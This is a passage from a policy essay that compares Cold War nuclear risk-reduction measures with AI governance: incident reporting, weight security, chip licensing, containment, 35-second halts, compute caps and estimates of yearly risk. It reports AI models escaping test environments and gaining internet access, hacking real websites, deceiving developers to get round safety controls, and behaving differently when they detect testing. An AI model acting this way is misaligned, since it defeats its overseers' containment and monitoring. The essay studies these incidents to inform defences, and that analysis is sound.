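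The naval rules worked largely because officers could complain to each other and a navy could then discipline a pilot. With autonomous craft, the navy would have to change the software instead. This could work better than disciplining one pilot, since a correction reaches every craft of the same type, but until the software is corrected, they can all have the same fault. Each craft's records would show what it did, which would help at a yearly review. The records might also show how it recognises a target, so navies would probably hand over only part of them.

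It isn't clear whether removing the crew makes an encounter more or less dangerous. Commanders may take more risks with a drone because losing it kills nobody, but for the same reason the country that loses it has less cause to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a planned strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The danger is greater when a drone meets a crewed ship, because the sailors may have only seconds to decide whether it is attacking. The pledge Bessent described wouldn't help them, at least in its narrow version, because a drone flying too close is not a major military operation.

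### Companies hold the facts

During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and the warning systems, so officials could investigate an incident themselves. When a frontier model misbehaves, the company that runs it usually knows first and has the records. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because companies and universities understand the systems, but only governments can manage an international crisis.

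Laws that require companies to report serious incidents are one way to close the gap. These reports inform governments about companies, much as the notices agreed in 1971 and 1988 informed governments about each other. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports.

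| Rule | Incident | Deadline for first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious security breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

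New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Such deadlines suit a regulator who wants to learn from an incident, but they are far too long for a crisis, because a fast line between governments is little use if a company can take several days to tell its own government.

The definitions of a reportable incident also leave gaps. In California, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. A system that deceives its developer to get round safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but not if it does so in a test meant to provoke that behaviour. An agent that escaped into a foreign network and injured nobody might therefore not be reportable, even though the other government might mistake it for an attack. California's emergency office may pass reports on to the federal government but doesn't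 have to.

Karson and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is still underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel now because that will take time too. They note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Beijing has at least begun to prepare. Singer wants American companies closely involved in the talks, with their own interests in mind. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could try out cooperation before Washington does. That might help experts agree on definitions, but a state can't speak for American forces in a crisis. The practical answer is probably to require a phone call to CAISI within about an hour when an incident may have crossed a border, with the full report to follow.

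### Whose system was it?

A missile is launched from a visible place, but an AI agent can run on rented computers in several countries. Anyone can download some of the best Chinese models and run them without the developer's knowledge, so the developer may have nothing to report. Karson and Koh propose that each side use the channel only to share what it has observed, without assigning blame. This would work for a criminal gang or a runaway system that threatens both countries. It is less useful when one government wants to know whether the other is responsible for an attack, and that question is already on the agenda. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes how Washington prepared to raise such attacks at the September summit.

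A government that attacked could also lie and call the attack an accident. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent damaging a port's computers, and think an accident is three times as likely as an attack. Washington then tells them that the agent escaped from a company. If Washington would send that message after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of attacks as a cover story, the message raises the odds of an accident from three to one to only nine to one.

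Now suppose the message also explains how to find and stop every copy of the agent. A real attacker would rarely reveal that. If Washington would reveal it after 90% of accidents but only 3% of attacks, the odds rise to 90 to one in favor of an accident. So the most convincing message helps the other side end the damage, and the two governments could agree beforehand on what it should contain.

### What an admission gives away

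A developer that reports a model's escape also reveals that the model can escape, and the details might help a rival copy the ability or exploit the weakness. Companies have commercial reasons to stay silent too. Xiao reports that the Chinese firm Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, after a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in the model. A developer could reasonably fear that a rival's government would treat any admission the same way.

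Launch notices dealt with a similar problem by leaving out a submarine's exact position. An AI notice could likewise describe the effects of an incident and how to limit them, without explaining how the model works. Singer sets a similar limit for talks about testing. The two sides could discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not specialist biological knowledge that could increase the risk, or the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data.

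This reply is convincing for incidents that the other country will notice anyway. An agent already loose in Chinese networks is no more secret than a missile in flight. But if a company contains a dangerous failure inside its own building, nobody abroad will know unless the company tells them. Governments will probably stay silent about most of these near misses, so the channel is unlikely to build the full record of cases that 玉渊谭天 hopes for.

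### Can a call arrive in time?

Software can spread faster than officials can confer. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a very simple program by today's standards, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. In Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system from a third country, the US and Chinese governments might have only minutes to act together.

Preparation can save some of that time. The nuclear risk reduction centres use standard forms, and Karson and Koh want a shared form for AI incidents too. For containing a runaway program, engineers may be more useful than diplomats. The people dealing with the escaped OpenAI agent had help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and they didn't have to ask Beijing for it. But Xiao says that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, so many of them would not know whom to call.

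A message that arrives too late to stop the damage can still prevent retaliation if people make that decision and take hours or days over it. If either military let software respond to an apparent attack within seconds, no hotline could be fast enough to prevent retaliation. This is the best reason to want a clear version of the Shenzhen pledge.

A hotline also depends on someone being able to stop the system. When Johnson used it in June 1967 to explain the movements of American aircraft to Kosygin, the fleet could still recall them. If an AI system escaped control and attacked, a president could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack but still be unable to end it. The warning would at least let the other country disconnect the machines under threat.

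## What would locks, lower alert and deep cuts mean for AI?

Coded locks, lower alert and deep cuts changed the weapons and how ready they were, unlike hotlines and notices, which changed what governments told each other. Locks, lower alert and cuts all have rough counterparts for AI, though most of the stronger versions are still proposals.

| Nuclear measure | Counterpart for AI | In use by late 2026 | Only proposed |
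| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coded locks | Protecting models from theft; controlling who can use the chips | Encryption and access limits at AI companies; optional location software for chips | Chips that stop working without a valid government licence |
| Lower alert | Human approval, training offline, fast halts | All three at OpenAI, for some of its work | Pauses that rival companies take together |
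| Deep cuts | Limits on training computation or on growth in ability | Legal duties for models above a computation threshold | Binding caps |

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Developers encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them and watch for large transfers. In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights of its most capable model, much as launching a Minuteman took two people. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and only one megabyte can leave each second, copying them takes nearly 12 days. Like a warhead lock, this limit is meant to delay a thief until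 someone notices. OpenAI added weight protection and encryption for its Astra model in 2026, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for AI model weights. The highest should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach that level and would need help from national security agencies.

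The owner of a model may never notice that its weights have been stolen, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The copy works at once unless it is encrypted, whereas someone who steals a warhead leaves an empty space in the bunker and still has to get past the lock. Weights that a company has published for download can't be locked up again. The closest thing to a coded lock would be encrypted weights that only approved chips could decrypt. Some of the parts exist, since Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can work on encrypted data and prove to a remote user which software they are running.

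### Chips that run only with a licence

Governments could also lock the chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A licensing scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a secret key that never leaves the chip.
2. The owner applies to a licensing body, which checks who has the chip and where it is. The body then issues a digitally signed licence for that chip, covering a set time or amount of computation.
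3. The chip checks the signature and keeps count of its own work. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new one.

The licensing body wouldn't have to send a stop order to a smuggled chip. It would only have to refuse the next licence.

The length of the licence raises the same always/never problem as nuclear weapons. If licences last a month, a smuggled chip keeps working for about two weeks on average. If they last a day, it stops within a day, but a two-day breakdown at the licensing body would shut down every chip it covers, including those that hospitals and banks depend on.

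Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until the buyer pays for a licence. A commercial lock is strong enough if breaking it costs more than the feature is worth, but a lock enforcing a government licence might have to resist another state that has the chips in its own laboratories. Even commercial limits can fail through the maker's own mistake. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it released software that removed the limit from one of them.

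Location reporting is simpler, and companies have made more progress with it. A trusted computer sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within four milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. Nvidia had built optional location software by December 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

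Smuggling is the main reason for American interest in location checks on chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. Location checks could have helped establish where the chips were.

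The United States put coded locks on its own weapons, whereas chip licences would put an American lock on chips that other countries buy. This would be like asking Moscow to accept American locks on Soviet missiles. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in one of its chips, and the company replied that its chips had no such features and should never have them. China might accept a design that its own engineers could inspect, with licences that needed both governments' signatures, but either government could then switch off the other's data centres by refusing to sign.

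### A lock that must also hold the system in

A coded lock only has to restrain people, because a warhead does nothing to open it, but an AI safeguard may also have to restrain the system it protects. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's computers. Afterward, OpenAI had other AI agents search its training environment for weaknesses. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), the agents found that nearly all the remaining connections had flaws that gave limited access to the internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network limits.

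Engineers at Sandia had attacked their colleagues' warhead locks in much the same way. But the warhead that a lock secured in 1975 was still the same in 1985, while AI models change from year to year. A containment system that holds this year's model may not hold next year's, so testing has to continue as new models are developed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection that the company relies on. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, lists four: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies more on containment and monitoring.

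Four layers help most if they fail independently, but a more capable model could weaken several at once. Monitoring, for example, depends partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warning that this reasoning doesn't always show a model's motives accurately.

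### Slower action and human approval

The equivalent of taking missiles off alert is to make an AI system wait before it does anything harmful or hard to undo. OpenAI, for example, generally requires staff who use its coding agent to run an automatic reviewer, which sends risky-looking actions back to the user for a decision.

Human approval becomes harder as agents do more. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% are flagged, a person has to judge 100 cases. At five minutes each, that takes more than eight hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. Flagging only 0.1% leaves time for proper checks but lets more actions through unchecked.

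Checking actions one at a time can also fail, because each action can look harmless even when the whole sequence does not. OpenAI has written that such checks no longer work for models that run for hours or days, and its monitors now examine the full sequence.

Making actions reversible reduces the need for human approval. A company can keep deleted files for a month or test new code on a copy of its system. But nobody can take back a secret that an AI agent has sent to an outsider. So it makes sense to reserve human approval for actions that affect anything outside the company's computers or that can't be undone on them.

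### Pauses and a 35-second halt

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In the first pause, announced on 18 August, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused development over safety. OpenAI's written policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks, and the company thought Astra might have reached that level.

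OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. A laboratory can act on a doubtful warning at once, because a mistaken pause wastes only time and money, whereas a nuclear commander should wait, because acting on such a warning could start a war.

The rule alone wasn't enough on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

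OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved. On 23 October it announced that frontier training had restarted without internet access. Access will stay cut off until the company considers its safeguards good enough.

OpenAI also built a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the shared machinery that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on whether a researcher remembered to include a stop command. Most of the 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that computers check only periodically, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, output stops too. General Lemnitzer feared that nuclear locks could disarm the country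 by failing in this way, but a laboratory can tolerate an accidental halt to its work.

A working halt would have made the September incident much shorter, but not as short as 35 seconds, because detecting the problem and getting a person to look at it took up to 18 minutes. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, 日本時事新聞 reports. If each took one action a second, they would take 10.8 million actions in those 18 minutes and another 350,000 during a 35-second halt. Faster detection would now help more than a faster halt, but it takes a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors.

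All these arrangements are strictest during research. Before a public release, OpenAI lets its staff use a model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. It calls this step a large change in risk and tests the model's behaviour beforehand. Commercial pressure pushes AI towards higher alert, because a model cut off from everything is of little use to customers, whereas a bomber in its hangar still helps to deter an attack.

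Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own research computers. It can't stop a stolen copy, or a published model that someone else is running.

Outsiders may soon be able to see more of such safeguards. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It admits that making these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

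### Will rivals pause too?

When President Bush took US bombers off alert in 1991, the United States became safer whether or not Moscow did the same. A company that pauses also protects itself from its own models, which helps explain why OpenAI stopped without waiting for anyone else. But a company that pauses alone loses ground every week its rivals keep working, and their models remain just as dangerous.

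Anthropic did not follow in August. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have been right about its own models, but this approach leaves each company to decide for itself when it is safe enough to continue.

Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked with staff in September about whether rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause. Competition law makes this harder because an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict supply. Public support for slowing down has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A short pause after an accident seems realistic without an agreement, but a pause of many months probably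 isn't realistic unless governments require it of everyone.

### How to count computation

The closest counterpart to a limit on warheads is a cap on the computation used to train a model. People measure this computation in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and can estimate the total in two ways.

The first uses the model. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. Two of the six produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct it:

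operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights, all used for every token, on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 3 × 10^25 operations.

The second method estimates the total number of operations from the hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of it, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^25 in 90 days. The two estimates nearly agree, as they should if a company has described its model and data centre honestly. A large gap would give an inspector good reason to ask questions.

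Existing laws use the number of operations in training to decide which models to cover. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to TensorFeed, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A developer may exceed either threshold if it meets the extra duties.

A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The cluster described above would reach that cap in about three days, and outside estimates put GPT-4, a model from 2023, at around twenty times that amount. The draft would also place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap, so a group small enough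 to go unmonitored could not exceed it quickly. No government has adopted the draft, and it is so far from current practice that governments would probably have to be very frightened to accept it.

### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are easier to find than warheads. A hundred thousand AI chips use well over 100 megawatts, and the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. Inspectors could also count the most advanced chips as they leave the few factories that make them, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories under the INF Treaty.

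Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A warhead has one purpose, but the same chips can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are using. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and the inspectors could rerun small parts of that training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

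Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips, as with missiles under New START. If 1% of the chips in a data centre worked on a forbidden run, checking 300 chips would give about a 95% chance of finding it. The method requires a complete list of data centres and a way to protect developers' secrets while inspectors look at their records. Rival governments have not yet tried it with each other.

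AI has no real counterpart to deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching workers cut it up, but they couldn't confirm that a model was gone by watching an engineer delete it, because a copy might exist elsewhere. A cap on computation can slow the arrival of more capable models, but it can't reliably remove those that already exist.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

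Unlike a limit of 1,550 warheads, which meant much the same in 2026 as in 2011, a limit on computation becomes looser over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

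If that pace continued for four years, the requirement would halve six times. A cap of 10^25 operations would then allow a model that would have needed 64 times as many operations at the start. The multiple would be about 11 if the requirement halved every 14 months, and nearly 800 if it halved every five months. A regulator could lower the cap each year to keep up, but it would have to know how fast methods were improving, and companies keep that information mostly secret. As the cap fell, it would also apply to smaller groups of chips, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses.

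Training computation also doesn't account for every source of a model's ability. A model can often solve harder problems when it uses more computation on each answer, and companies can have thousands of copies work together. So a fixed cap would probably limit AI's abilities for years, not decades, and for less time if AI speeds up the search for better methods.

### Limits on ability and the bills in Congress

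The alternative is to limit what models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's main safety policy doesn't depend on legal computation thresholds. OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't define the first limit.

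One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is easy to compute, but further training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests. Limits on ability, unlike limits on computation, don't loosen as algorithms improve. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, whereas a regulator can check planned computation beforehand.

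Three bills in Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models, and none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Federal control | Limit on growth in ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards | The regulator could require one |
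| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding safety standards | None |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing office, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban could help preserve a computation cap by slowing the discovery of better algorithms. But the bill sets no numerical limit, so its effect would depend on what officials were willing to demand.

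Anthropic has offered Congress a narrower draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This would work as an emergency brake but wouldn't limit how fast models improve before the danger becomes imminent.

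The SAFE AI Act would make emergency halt orders available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If algorithms kept improving at the pace Epoch AI estimated, developers could by then train a model with little more than a fifth of the computation it needs today.

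## Could such measures keep the yearly risk from AI low enough?

People could use the first very capable AI systems in two ways to deal with the dangers of later ones. They could gain time by giving AI limited jobs, such as finding software flaws, monitoring other AI systems or designing ways to inspect data centres, and accept some risk each year in the meantime. Or they could use AI to end the dangerous period permanently.

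Ending the danger would take both a reliable way to build AI that does what people intend and a way to stop anyone from building it carelessly. Some researchers hope that AI will do most of the technical work. A government or company might also use an advanced system to stop its rivals, but whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power, and a mistake might be irreversible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft treaty on computation, wants governments to halt development well before anyone can try this.

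Giving AI systems limited jobs is safer because people can check the results and correct mistakes. The time this gains depends on how fast the risk is growing.

### When the yearly risk keeps growing

A constant yearly risk can be acceptable for a long time if it is low enough. The risk from AI may not stay constant, because each generation of models can do more, including more harm. Suppose the yearly risk starts at p and multiplies by g every year, so that after t years it is p × g^t. A safeguard that cuts the risk k-fold leaves p × g^t / k. The risk is back at its starting level when g^t equals k, which takes

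t = ln k / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The cut delays every other level of risk by the same amount, whatever the starting risk was.

| Yearly growth in the risk | Delay from a twofold cut | Delay from a tenfold cut | Delay from a hundredfold cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 24 years | 48 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| Doubling | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
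| Fourfold | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

If coded locks reduced the number of people who could fire a nuclear weapon from 10,000 to 100, the benefit lasted as long as the locks did. But if a risk doubled every year, it would return to its original level less than seven years after a hundredfold cut.

A good record is also less reassuring when the risk is growing. If the yearly risk starts at 0.01% and doubles every year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10% over the first ten years and about 62% over the first thirteen.

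Nobody has measured g for AI, and a probability can't double forever. The danger could also rise in jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A tenfold cut in risk made just before a large jump might delay the danger very little.

To keep the yearly risk from rising, people have to improve safeguards at least as fast as the danger grows. A fairly small difference in the rate of improvement can decide whether the danger can be managed indefinitely. Suppose the danger without safeguards doubles every year, while safeguards become 1.8 times as effective. The remaining risk then grows by 11% a year and nearly triples in a decade. If safeguards instead become 2.2 times as effective each year, the remaining risk falls by 9% a year, and the total over all future years equals only 11 years of risk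 at the starting level.

This is the best argument for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants companies to slow down to give risk prevention "time to keep up", and says that progress would still seem fast. Suppose the danger doubles every year and safeguards improve 1.5-fold, so the risk grows by a third each year. If developers halve their pace, the danger takes two years to double, and the risk falls by about 6% a year, provided safety work continues at its old speed. Maintaining that speed may be difficult, because safety researchers need capable models to study and often work for the companies that are slowing down.

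Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in the essay, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

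One company's delay does little if others carry on, and companies can change their minds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, since Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be useful, but a promise a company can drop when it becomes expensive does not reliably lower g.

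The growth rate of the yearly risk also affects when to attempt a lasting solution. Suppose an attempt made today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each year of preparation cuts the remaining chance by a quarter. Waiting carries a yearly risk that starts at 1% and doubles every year. The best plan is to wait two years, which gives an 86% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 80% for an immediate attempt. If safeguards cut the yearly risk of waiting to a tenth, the best wait is about five years and the chance rises to 92%. Waiting much longer lowers it again because the yearly risk keeps doubling, so in this example buying time is valuable only as preparation for a lasting solution.

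### How high is the risk now?

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so the published risk figures are judgements. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which later surveyed nuclear specialists, held a forecasting tournament in 2022. In 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion.

| Group | Outcome | Median | If spread evenly, per year |
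| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 0.12% | 0.002% |

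The worried and sceptical groups barely changed their minds. But when the institute asked about a wider range of disasters over the next 1,000 years, their median estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement seems to have been about how soon the danger would arrive. The timing matters because a danger that grows slowly leaves time to improve safeguards.

These forecasts are old for such a fast-moving subject. The tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This error suggests that they also expected dangerous abilities to arrive later than they will, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction. The yearly figures in the table are also misleading if the risk is growing, since more of it would then fall in later years.

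The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such numbers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a sound estimate needs either similar past events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. The gap between 0.12% and 20% supports their argument. But governments still have to decide how much risk to allow, even if they refuse to estimate it.

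The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit of one in 100 million a year for the chance of human extinction from AI. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped to lead the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly accepted a one-off chance of about three in a million that a test would ignite the atmosphere. American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Most of the forecasts above, spread evenly over the years they cover, exceed even the reactor limit, although a reactor accident is a far smaller disaster than extinction.

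### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's August report, which covers its models up to 15 July 2026, rates the risk from misalignment (AI acting against the intentions of its developers or users) as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, points out that the previous rating was "very low". These ratings can't be compared directly with a risk of one in 10,000 a year.

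In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. A central claim is that the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, because they reason poorly unless they write their reasoning down, where monitors can read it, and they are bad at disguising their actions. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably right for now but expects it to become less true as models improve.

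METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

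This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their doubts about monitoring fit other incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three cases they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when it searched its old records after the incidents at OpenAI.

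An assessment that relies on models having limited abilities has to be repeated for each new generation. METR (2025) relied partly on limited abilities when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. The following March, METR (2026) was concerned that models' awareness of being tested made alignment tests less informative. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned. If tests catch nine-tenths of those, about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If tests catch only a fifth because models can often tell they are being tested, the share rises to about 8%.

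Anthropic's assessment of AI that speeds up AI research is similarly uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI speeds up its own development, g could rise.

### The case for managing AI like other technologies

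Narayanan and Kapoor think society can manage AI for the long term, mainly through resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a fraudster's request for help with an email often looks the same as a salesperson's. They would therefore put most defences at the points an attack must get through to do damage. Email filters, software updates and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese model or no model at all.

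In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite example is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and testing their own code with the same automatic tools that attackers used, and society didn't restrict computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI now.

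They also expect organisations to let AI make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paper clips when told to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. OpenAI's response to the September escape offers some support for this, since the company stopped training and chose to start again. But this gradual testing works only if AI behaves the same way when the stakes rise, and AI's awareness of being tested makes that less certain. AI companies are also quickly handing their own work to AI. In a list of complaints, Calvin cited a figure of 26% for the share of AI development tasks that Anthropic's model Claude now leads.

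Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that its true probability is zero, which they don't say about nuclear war. If there is an even chance that the yearly risk is zero, there is at least an even chance that the catastrophe will never happen. Finding out whether the risk is zero would therefore be extremely valuable, but the possibility that it is doesn't justify treating it as zero in the meantime.

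They are more convincing on misuse than on loss of control. Once a company fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it, however many copies of a model exist, so good defences can keep working as AI spreads. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about slow change in the labour market, but doubts that this is the question that matters. A system could be dangerous inside one laboratory long before the rest of the economy adopted it.

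### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

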